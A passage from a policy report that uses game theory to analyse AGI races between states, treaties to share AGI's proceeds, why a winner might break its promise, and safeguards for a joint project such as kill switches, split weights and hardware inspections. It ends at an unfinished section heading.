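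By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It faces a prisoner's dilemma if this is worth more than the added danger:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If the danger is worth more, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too. (The study calls this a coordination game, and its payoffs have the structure of a stag hunt.)

In the AGI example, let x be 0.2 and let acceleration bring a 10% chance of losing everything. Each country expects about 5,000 units on average, so c is 500. If the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, the left-hand side is about 3,000, and both countries accelerate. If a treaty guarantees a 60–40 split, the left-hand side falls to 600, which is still above c. At 55–45 it is 300, and restraint becomes stable. Sharing can therefore make restraint stable even if the danger stays the same.

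Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. If each country commits to one pace throughout, restraint can last only if steady development earns enough extra before then. With no treaty and a 10% chance of AGI arriving each year, the steady country in this example would need to earn about 280 units a year more than it would by accelerating. If the chance were 50%, it would need to earn 2,500 more. In practice, accelerating might well earn a country more even before AGI arrives, which would make restraint harder.

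Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, models a more hostile choice facing the United States and China. They would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single encounter each does best by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make cooperation harder. So does repeated interaction, which in many other games helps players cooperate. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes growing risks to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

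The shared danger deters only some kinds of cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that a state is less likely to break an agreement if it expects to suffer from the risks it creates. But a state that wants to reach AGI first may still cheat unless its rival can detect the cheating. Detection also deters less as AGI approaches, because there is less time left to punish a cheater.

If a state cares only about its lead over its rival, the danger of a race gives it no reason to share, because neither state would be ahead after an equal split or after a disaster that left both with nothing.

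### Would a common project be safer?

All of these arguments for pooling assume that it would reduce the danger, which isn't certain. In Tan's model, safety comes from time spent on research. If two years of research make AGI 90% safe, four years make it 99% safe and one year only 68%. A common body, free from competition, could take four years instead of two, which would remove nine tenths of the danger. But if it combined both countries' researchers and computers and finished in one year instead of two, it could more than triple the danger.

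Some people doubt that speed is harmful overall. In the Perry World House collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Abraham and colleagues accept that faster development might not be more dangerous. They suggest that it could cause small accidents early on, and that the public reaction could then slow the race.

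If pooling were more dangerous than racing, states with linear utility would have no reason to sign. For example, a joint project with a 12% chance of disaster would leave an average of 8,800 units to divide, less than the 9,000 expected from a race with a 10% chance. Two states with logarithmic utility would still sign, because each would value an even split of the riskier project at about 1,800 units and the race at 63. They would sign out of fear of defeat, even though the treaty would make a disaster more likely.

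Going fast may not serve a state's interests even if nobody cooperates. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that people who are plainly racing may still be wrong to think speed is good for them. A government that accepted this would slow down without a treaty, so the danger of a race would give it less reason to share AGI.

### When states disagree about the danger

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Tan cites a 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated a 10–20% risk of extinction. These figures are for the danger of AI as a whole. A treaty could remove much less than that, and some governments may think it would remove none.

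Two states can still reach a bargain if only one is worried. Suppose both have linear utility and even odds of winning a prize of 10,000 units, and one sees a 10% danger in racing while the other sees none. The worried state needs about 4,500 units to agree to share and the other needs slightly more than 5,000, which leaves a surplus of about 500. If they divide the surplus equally, the worried state gets 47.5% of the prize and the other gets 52.5%. Because the worried state accepts a smaller share to get its rival to stop racing, a government hoping for better terms has a reason to play down its fears.

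Keeping the bargain is harder, because restraint in a stag hunt is stable only if both sides believe that cheating is dangerous enough. A state that sees no danger would gain by cheating, and a rival that knows this should prepare to race too. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits the same way.

The benefit of a promised share depends just as much on whether the laggard believes precautions work. In the earlier example, a promise of 44.4% made the race completely safe. But a laggard that thinks precautions are pointless will drop them all to get the winner's 5,556 units instead of the loser's 4,444. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.2 again, and the chance of disaster returns to 80%. Only an equal split removes this laggard's reason to overtake.

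It can be even worse if both states take the danger seriously but each trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own AGI would be 90% safe and its rival's only 80% safe. In Tan's example, this raises the advantage of deploying first from 8,900 units to 18,900. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium", because each state believes it would be saving the world from the other's carelessness. A small accident could make both states race harder if it convinced them that a disaster would be worse than they had thought.

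Dividing the proceeds equally wouldn't solve this. Each state would still value going first 10,400 units more than having its rival go first, mainly because it expects its rival to cause a disaster that no payment could make up for. A joint project could remove the motive to go first, but only if both governments trusted the project's safety work more than they trusted each other's.

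## Would the winner keep its promise?

A promise to share AGI can make the race safer or protect the loser from ruin, but only if states believe the winner will share it. By the time the winner has to share, the race is over and it has already had whatever benefit the promise could bring.

### A plan its maker will abandon

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates time inconsistency with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build there anyway, and the government ends up paying for the dams and levees.

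The government looks ahead, its aims never change, and at each moment it does what is best from then on. But by the time it decides about the levees, people have already chosen whether to build, so it has no reason to consider how its decision could influence that choice. A fixed rule, such as a law against building on the plain, would give a better result than choosing the best action each time.

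The winner of an AGI race would be in a similar position. Its promise might persuade a rival to sign a treaty or take more precautions before the race ends, but after that, the winner would give up part of its gains and get nothing in return by keeping its word.

### Solving the game from the end

Economists analyse a game like this by *backward induction*. They work out what the last player to move will do, then what the others will do if they expect that. Suppose the treaty divides 10,000 units equally, and everyone knows that the winner cares only about its own resources and can safely keep all of the units.

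The winner keeps everything at stage three. Both states expect this at stage two, so they race as hard as they would without a treaty. Signing at stage one therefore gains them nothing.

The treaty also fails to make the race safer. In the model of competing teams, when the leader was ahead by 0.2, promising the laggard 44.4% of the prize removed an 80% chance of disaster. If the laggard doesn't believe the promise, that risk returns in full.

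This result depends on what we assume about the winner. A winner that cared about its rival would give it something voluntarily, though usually much less than half, and one that doubted it could seize everything might prefer to hand over the promised share.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Fearon found the same difficulty in disputes that lead to war. Two states may understand each other perfectly and both prefer peace, but still fail to reach a settlement because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Their distrust comes from the situation rather than from doubts about each other's character. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists "time inconsistency" among the reasons that rational states fight.

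Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power keep such promises from being credible. For example, suppose two states with linear utility are equally likely to win a war today, but one is about to develop AGI and would then be certain to win. A war at either time would destroy a fifth of the 10,000 units at stake.

- After the shift, the stronger state could get 8,000 units by fighting, so it would never settle for less. The most it can credibly promise its rival is the other 2,000.
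- By attacking today, the weaker state has an even chance of 8,000 units, which is worth 4,000 on average.

The weaker state therefore attacks, although both states would be better off with 5,000 units each. It would wait only if war destroyed at least a third of the prize.

Even a completely selfish winner can credibly promise others a share worth as much as it saves by not having to fight for the rest. But if AGI let it disarm other powers without bloodshed, avoiding a fight would save it almost nothing, so it could credibly promise them almost nothing.

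The speed of the shift matters because a state that is losing ground slowly can put off going to war. If its rival's chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points a year, the state loses little by keeping the peace for another year, and it can still threaten to fight. AI could make the shift much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that advanced AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

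Fearon points out that the declining state in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. But attacking may not solve its problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting makes the rising state's promise more believable. Destroying a rival's data centres, for instance, would delay its AGI project, but the two states would face the same problem again once the rival had rebuilt them.

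Fearon suggests that the problem may ease if the rising state can reliably transfer some of the sources of its power. A common AGI project would have to arrange roughly this kind of transfer.

### How tempting is it to keep everything?

A winner with logarithmic utility has little to gain by cheating, since keeping the whole prize instead of half raises its utility only from 3.70 to 4. If a failed attempt to seize the whole prize would leave it with 1 unit, a 7.5% chance of failure is enough to deter it. Deterring a winner with linear utility would take a chance of about 50%. These thresholds are the same as the risks of disaster that would deter a state from secretly building AGI first.

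The seizure could fail if, for example, the rival's nuclear weapons still worked or the winner's own officers refused to carry it out. A small risk of such a failure would deter a cautious winner much more effectively than a fine. A certain fine would have to be at least 5,000 units to deter it, whereas a 7.5% risk of ruin would do so with an average loss of only about 750 units.

But the risk would deter the winner only if failure meant ruin. If a failed seizure left it with 1,000 units, the chance of failure would have to be 30% to deter it. If it could go back to its promised 5,000, the risk of failure would not deter it, however high.

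Ordinary penalties probably wouldn't make the winner keep its promise. Forethought argues that sanctions and a damaged reputation don't matter to a state that can dominate all the others by breaking its word. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment could change what states want when they think their survival is at stake.

The winner's temptation to break its promise also depends on how much of the prize the treaty lets it keep. The table shows how likely ruin must be to deter the winner.

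| Winner's share under the treaty | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% | 56% | 80% |

If a treaty gives the leader 80% of the prize because it is likely to win, the leader will have relatively little reason to cheat when it does win. The laggard would have a much stronger reason to cheat if it won, because it would have to give away that 80%. An unequal treaty may therefore be fairly stable unless the laggard wins.

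### Cheating before the race is over

A state could also break the agreement earlier, by secretly training a system that the treaty forbids. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, models this case. In the model, the other side also races once it discovers the violation.

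Aarne and Petrie assign a value of 1 to continued cooperation and 0 to either defeat or catastrophe. If victory is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheater's chance of winning. This is better than cooperating only if the chance of winning is above 74%. Quick detection should keep that chance well below 74%, because the other side can respond before the cheater builds a large lead.

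The result depends heavily on the value of victory. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that value resources linearly and states that are mostly content with what they have. That is close to the 1.42 that square-root utility implies if cooperation means an even split of the 10,000 units. With linear utility, victory is worth 2, and cheating is the better choice once the chance of winning exceeds 56%. With logarithmic utility, victory is worth only 1.08, and even certain victory wouldn't justify a 10% risk of catastrophe.

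Inspections that deter early cheating may not deter the eventual winner. A state that starts a secret project could lose the race that follows, but once a state has a decisive advantage, it no longer has to worry about that. If the technology is working safely, much of the risk of catastrophe may also have passed.

### How much trust does a state need before signing?

Backward induction assumes that each state is sure its rival will cheat. A government would probably be unsure, since it can't know who will lead the rival or how safe a seizure will look to them.

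A state with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, which intends to keep its own promise, should sign the treaty if it thinks the chance that its rival would keep its promise is above about 8%. Honouring the treaty lowers the state's utility by 0.30 if it wins, and raises it by 3.70 if it loses and its rival honours the treaty. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the threshold is 0.30 ÷ 3.70. A state with linear utility should not sign even if it is certain that its rival would keep its promise, because half the prize is worth slightly less to it than the race.

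These figures assume that signing doesn't reduce the state's own chance of winning, but it might. A state that complied with limits on training would fall behind one that secretly ignored them, and inspections could reveal its methods to its rival. The table shows how likely a rival must be to keep its promise before an honest state should sign, if the honest state would have even odds of winning without the treaty.

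| Utility function | Odds stay at 50% | Odds fall to 40% | Odds fall to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | certainty is not enough | certainty is not enough | certainty is not enough |
| Square root | 42% | 52% | 64% |
| Logarithmic | 8% | 23% | 43% |
| Reciprocal | 0.01% | 17% | 38% |

The most cautious states are the most sensitive to a drop in their chance of winning. With reciprocal utility, a state whose chance stays the same should sign even if it thinks its rival is almost certain to cheat. But if signing lowers its chance by 10 percentage points, it should sign only if the rival is at least 17% likely to pay. A treaty that pools only the proceeds and doesn't limit either side's research would avoid this drop, so it requires less trust than one that limits both sides' research.

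However, when so little trust is enough to justify signing, a signature is weak evidence that a state will keep its promise. A state that plans to cheat also has a reason to sign, because it gives up nothing if it wins and might receive 5,000 units if it loses. Each side should therefore expect both honest and dishonest rivals to sign.

Slight trust would also do little to slow the race. If a state has logarithmic utility and thinks its rival is 8% likely to pay, losing is worth 0.3 to it. Winning is worth 3.7 if it intends to pay and 4 if it doesn't, so it has a strong incentive to win either way.

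### When repeated dealings keep states honest

Governments often keep promises even when they would gain from breaking them once. Kydland and Prescott's other example was patents. After someone has invented a product, the public would benefit if anyone could copy it. But a government that cancelled patents would discourage future inventors, so it does better to honor them.

The same reasoning can apply to two states that deal with each other year after year. Suppose that each complies as long as the other does, and that both stop cooperating for good after any violation. Four symbols describe a state's choice:

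- **c** is what it receives each year while both comply.
- **d** is what it receives in the year it cheats and the other complies.
- **n** is what it receives each year after cooperation has broken down.
- **δ** (delta) is how much it values a payoff next year relative to the same payoff this year. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient state has a δ close to 1.

Assume that d is larger than c, and c is larger than n. Complying forever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating now is worth d this year and n in every later year, or d + δn ÷ (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

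c ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ d + δn ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c ≥ d − δ(d − n), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (d − c) ÷ (d − n)

The numerator is what the state gains by cheating for a year, and the denominator is how far its income falls afterwards. Suppose two states share an annual income of 100 units equally. A state that cheats gets 80 instead of 50 for one year, and then both get 20 a year because they spend the rest on an arms race. The condition is δ ≥ 30 ÷ 60, so each state complies if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

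A "year" in this formula stands for the time it takes to discover cheating and respond. If a state discounts each calendar year by 10%, the agreement survives a delay of six years but not seven. During an intelligence explosion the tolerable delay could be much shorter, because a cheater could gain far more before anyone noticed.

A known end date would be a problem too. If both states knew that AGI would arrive in exactly ten years and make their past conduct irrelevant, they would have no future cooperation to protect in the tenth year, so both would cheat. Expecting this, they would have no reason to comply in the ninth year either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both would cheat from the start.

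If the date of AGI's arrival is uncertain, states have no known last year to reason back from. Instead, the chance that AGI arrives within the year lowers δ. A state that would otherwise value next year's income at 95% of this year's would have a δ of about 0.86 if that chance were 10%. If the chance were above about 47%, its δ would be below 0.5 and it would cheat.

### When one violation settles everything

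The condition relies on the victim being able to retaliate. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever is shot dead can't retaliate by refusing to cooperate next time.

If breaking an AGI treaty gave a state permanent control, the state's income would never fall to n. In the example, it would get 80 units in the first year and could then take all 100 every year, compared with 50 a year for complying. Cheating would leave it better off in every year, so no value of δ would be high enough to make complying the better choice.

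Patience could even make a state more likely to seize control. Suppose a state that seizes control loses 1,000 units once, then gains an extra 50 units a year. A state with a δ of 0.9 values that gain at about 500 in total, so it wouldn't seize control, but a state with a δ of 0.99 values it at about 5,000, so it would. In Powell's model, too, a state prefers to fight over a large shift in power only if it cares enough about the future.

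Even a violation that might fail can weaken the incentive to keep the agreement. If it has a 25% chance of giving the cheater permanent control and otherwise leads to the usual breakdown, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the chance is above 37.5%, no amount of patience is enough to make keeping the agreement worthwhile.

It isn't clear how likely a winner that broke its promise would be to dominate the other states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI doesn't give its first developer a decisive strategic advantage, the winner can't dominate the other nations, at least if they act together, and they may catch up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* found that early leads could either shrink or grow in simulations of economic competition. In some cases, they shrank because technology spread and investment was hard to adjust. In others, even a modest lead grew into extreme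 dominance, because deploying AI produced data for improving it and profits to pay for more infrastructure. A follower got much better returns by acting while the gap was still small.

Repeated dealings therefore help most when rivals can still catch up after losing the race. They can then punish a cheater, but they also have less to fear from losing. If AGI brings permanent dominance, a treaty would be worth much more to them, but they would have no way to retaliate once someone broke it.

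Forethought suggests avoiding the decisive moment by keeping both powers growing in step. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small violations before they became large ones. Arms control is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals in the SALT and START treaties, which relied on satellites and inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited missile defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation. States might similarly agree to keep some way of disabling each other's AI. But Forethought warns that the technologies a state would need to pull ahead might be easy to build up in secret.

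### Changes of government and the right to leave

The government that signs a treaty may not be the one that has to keep it. Powell's reasons why bargainers can't commit themselves include that one US Congress can't bind another and that there is no authority above states.

Suppose the winning country changes government five times while it owes the loser payments, and each change has a 20% chance of bringing in leaders who stop them. The chance that the payments continue through all five changes is about 33%. If we treat any interruption as total default, a 33% chance is enough for a rival with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning to sign, but a rival with square-root utility and the same odds would need 42%.

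A treaty could also collapse before anyone breaks it. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration immediately affects what people expect of future policy, and therefore what they do now. If a party won an election after promising to keep AGI for its own country, the rival might start racing again the next day.

States can also leave a treaty legally. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the United States left in 2002. Such clauses make a treaty easier to sign, but they could remove most of the benefit of a deal to share AGI.

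For example, suppose two states with logarithmic utility each have a 50% chance of winning and agree to an even split, but either may withdraw. A year later, research results give one state a 95% chance of winning. Racing is now worth 3.8 to that state and the treaty 3.7, so it leaves. The other state is left with a 5% chance, worth 0.2. If each was equally likely to become the leader, signing was worth 2 on average, the same as racing without a treaty. If the odds had moved only to 80–20, both states would have stayed and kept the treaty's full benefit.

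A notice period would give the lagging state some time to respond. But if technology were advancing ten times faster than usual, six months' notice would allow as much progress as now takes five years. A treaty could forbid withdrawal altogether, although a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the ban.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft of an interim treaty. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Waiting avoids locking in major decisions before anyone understands the technology, but members could end up renegotiating just when one of them has become much stronger than the rest. The draft's safeguards are partly meant to stop the United States from taking over the project's data centres once AGI exists. If it could, the other members would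 have little to bargain with in those talks.

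## Can a common body be built so that no member can seize or bypass it?

If a common body built AGI itself, its members would not have to rely on the winner of a race to share the technology afterwards. But they would have to protect the body from each other. The country that hosts its laboratories could seize them, or a member could secretly build a better AI and leave the others with an obsolete project.

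### What would stop the host from taking over?

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" includes safeguards against a takeover by the United States, which would have 52% of the votes. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree.

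The rule about votes could be weaker than it looks. Companies would get no votes. If they bought all of the 23% of equity open to new investors, and the rule counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then need only the other founders' consent.

A government that was ready to break the treaty could ignore the votes anyway, so the plan adds physical safeguards:

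- **Location.** Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries.
- **Kill switches.** The leaders of every founding member could shut the data centres down.
- **Split weights.** Decrypting the model weights, which the founders would hold in parts, would take the consent of six of the nine.

Whether these safeguards would restrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage depends on where the advantage comes from. If it comes from running the AI in the project's data centres, shutting them down removes it. But if the United States had already used the AI to build its own weapons and factories, it would keep those after a shutdown and might then be strong enough to capture the foreign data centres too. The safeguards therefore work best before any member has made much use of AGI outside the project.

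A host that controls the buildings could disable a shutdown switch by cutting the line that carries its signal. Chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission would be safer, because cutting the line would turn them off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions a similar arrangement, in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them.

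Splitting the weights protects a stored copy, but the chips have to decrypt the model to run it, so its security in use depends on how well the chips resist tampering. Forethought proposes this safeguard only "if technically feasible". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that the security features built into AI chips still have severe weaknesses, including reliance on suppliers that the parties may not trust.

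A shutdown switch can deter a takeover even if it might fail. Suppose the United States expects 5,200 of the 10,000 units under the treaty. It would get all 10,000 units if a takeover succeeded, but only 1,000 if the other members shut the project down in time. A 28% chance of a shutdown is enough to deter it if its utility is logarithmic, but the chance has to be about 53% if its utility is linear.

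### How many hands on the switch?

If any founder could shut the project down alone, one hostile or panicking government could do so without good reason. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests a mechanism that disables important hardware only when a set number of parties agree. For example, suppose each of the eight founders other than the United States has a 2% chance per year of wanting a shutdown without good reason, and a 50% chance of responding to a real takeover. If they decide independently, the results are:

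| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance of a needless shutdown each year | Chance of a shutdown after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 99.6% |
| Three | 0.04% | 86% |

Requiring three founders to agree to a shutdown almost eliminates needless shutdowns and still leaves a strong deterrent. But the founders might not decide independently, since the United States could threaten or pay several of them at once.

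Paying them could be cheap. The eight would share 15% of the equity, or about 1.9% each on average. The United States could offer five of them double their share in return for help decrypting the weights. It would give up less than 19% of the prize and keep 81% instead of 52%, while the other three founders and the rest of the world would get nothing. The three excluded founders could still stop this if three were enough for a shutdown, but not if it took four. The number of founders needed for a shutdown should therefore be no higher than the number that a group able to decrypt the weights could leave out.

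Non-founding countries would have no switch. China could join the organisation and buy equity, but it would depend on American allies to protect its investment.

### Copies for both sides

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes giving both countries the technology instead of locking it away from them. An AI model is software, so a country can share it at almost no cost and still have it. If the United States and China always gave each other their best models, neither could get ahead. But either could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

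Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory better than any other in the world. It might be formed by merging OpenAI with the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the US and Chinese governments would channel their AI investments into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times as much could run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model.

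Under this plan, neither country would gain much by seizing the laboratory's model, because the other would already have it. But the plan makes secret projects easier, because each government could use its copy to develop a successor and share nothing. The laboratory would have to stay ahead of two governments that both had its latest model and half of the computing power.

### Shares instead of a treaty

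Bostrom's "open global investment" model needs no treaty body. One or more companies would develop AGI under the host country's regulations and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including in rival countries. In one version, a single American company issues several classes of shares with different voting rights and caps each foreign country's ownership, perhaps at 20%. The American government promises not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. The company puts some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

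The model relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. It would also give rich and powerful Americans a personal reason to oppose expropriation, since they would own shares too. American defence contractors protect themselves in a similar way, by lobbying and spreading factories across politically important districts. But Bostrom notes that an AGI company would employ few people for its size and might be blamed for mass unemployment, so it would be a more tempting target for expropriation.

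This design would be the easiest of the three to start, because investors can already buy shares in several of the companies involved. But it would give foreigners the least protection once a government could ignore its own courts without fear of retaliation. Even a government that respected shareholders' rights might ban exports of the most advanced AI, so a foreign country could receive dividends and still fall behind militarily. Bostrom thinks China might continue its own project for this reason. He defends the model by arguing that China would have even stronger reasons to race against an American government project or a company it could not invest in.

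### Members that hold back

A joint project could also fail because its members contribute too little. Economists call it *hidden action* when one party can see the result of another's behaviour but not the behaviour itself. The project could count the money and chips each member supplied, but it could not easily tell whether a government had sent its best researchers.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for groups that produce something together. Suppose two states each send research talent to a joint project. Each unit of talent produces 10 units of output there. A state that sends e units gives up work at home worth e² ÷ 2 units of output, because the more talent it sends, the more useful the next unit would have been at home.

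- **Best for both together:** each sends 10 units of talent. They produce 200 and bear costs of 50 each, which leaves 100.
- **What they do if they split the output equally:** each receives only 5 of every 10 units it adds, so it stops at 5 units of talent. They produce 100 and bear costs of 12.5 each, which leaves 75.

A smaller share makes the problem worse. A founder of Forethought's organisation with 1.9% of the equity would send only 0.19 units of talent, while the United States would send 5.2.

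Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why no other way of dividing the whole output solves this. If output falls by one unit, nobody knows who held back, so the rule has to cut every member's payment by about one unit to deter them all. In a team of nine, those cuts add up to nine units, but if the team always divides everything it produces, total payments fall by only one.

The members could solve the problem by agreeing to give some of the output away. In the example, each state could receive 90 if the project produced at least 200, and nothing otherwise. If both states sent 10 units of talent, each would gain 40 after costs, and a state that sent fewer would receive nothing. An outsider would receive the other 20, or the whole output if the project missed its target. Holmstrom argues that this gives companies with outside owners an advantage over partnerships. For an AGI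 project, the outsiders might be countries that had not joined.

This rule has its own commitment problem. If the project produced 199, the members would all prefer to divide it among themselves. If they expected to do that, they would hold back from the start.

Member states might also put their researchers to work on a secret project rather than leave them idle. If two states split the joint project's gains equally, each keeps half of what its researchers add to that project but everything they produce in a secret one. A state therefore gains by diverting any researcher who would be more than half as productive in secret as on the joint project.

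### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections could deter secret projects, but states rarely agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't explain this by itself, because a state could prove its compliance by giving inspectors full access. In their model, if inspections only revealed whether a state was complying, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

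But inspectors also learn things that could help their own side in a conflict. For an agreement to work, inspections must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If the minimum needed for deterrence is higher than the maximum the inspected state can safely reveal, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

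The AGI example can roughly illustrate both limits. Suppose a treaty divides 10,000 units equally between two states. A state with a secret project wins everything if the project goes undetected, but if its rival detects it, the treaty ends and they race at even odds. The inspecting state can also break the treaty and race, using whatever its inspectors have discovered.

| Utility function | Chance of detection needed to deter a secret project | Chance of winning above which the inspector breaks the treaty |
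|---|---|---|
| Linear | certainty is not enough | 50% |
| Square root | 59% | 70% |
| Logarithmic | 15% | 92% |
| Reciprocal | 0.02% | 99.99% |

Two states with logarithmic utility could reach an agreement under a wide range of conditions. Fairly weak inspections would deter cheating, and the inspector would prefer to race only if what it learned made it almost sure of winning. With square-root utility, inspections would have to be much better, and revealing even moderately valuable secrets would destroy the deal.

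According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, but the great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

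Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the restricted technology is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian technology, or close to other secrets. It should be milder when civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country. Large data centres are easy to spot, and companies own many of them. But the same chips can run a civilian model or a military one, and an inspector who saw the code might be able to copy it. By these criteria, China's government would probably find inspections more threatening than America's would.

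Common ownership should make the trade-off easier, because the members would already know their joint laboratory's methods and have less to hide from each other. Inspectors would mainly need to confirm that nobody had a large number of chips elsewhere.

### Could a member hide a data centre?

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two rely on devices attached to them, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews, and spying. States could introduce these three with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal workforce. A determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers improve them.

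Physical inspections are also ready to use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they need a lot of staff and can't monitor a site continuously. Some newer methods are still in laboratory tests and pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that reruns declared work on a single rack of chips to see whether the results match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to rely on the chips inside.

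All of these pilots check data centres that inspectors already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden ones is the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A hundred chips would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

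These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state concealed a data centre, others could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules.

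How much a hidden data centre matters depends on what the treaty forbids. The table compares the limit above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs with the limit above which Forethought's organisation would have to approve a member's own training. It assumes that each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum speed.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations (Scher and colleagues) | Time to reach 10^27 operations (Forethought) |
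|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

The higher limit is much easier to enforce. A common project could also tolerate some cheating, because a hidden project would have to overtake the members' own AGI before it gave anyone a decisive advantage. Under a ban, there would be no other AGI to overtake. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation, so the limit on computation would have to fall over time. A member might also steal the common project's weights, which would let it skip most of the training and need chips mainly to run the model.

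Future chips are easier to control than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that print their finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Hidden chips would then mostly be ones sold before the treaty, so each year without monitoring adds to the number a state might hide.

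Governments have hardly begun to discuss inspections. In May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as vulnerable to disputes about access, verification and relative advantage. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the talks to an exchange of technical advice and leaving access to American models off the agenda.

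### What a departing member takes with it

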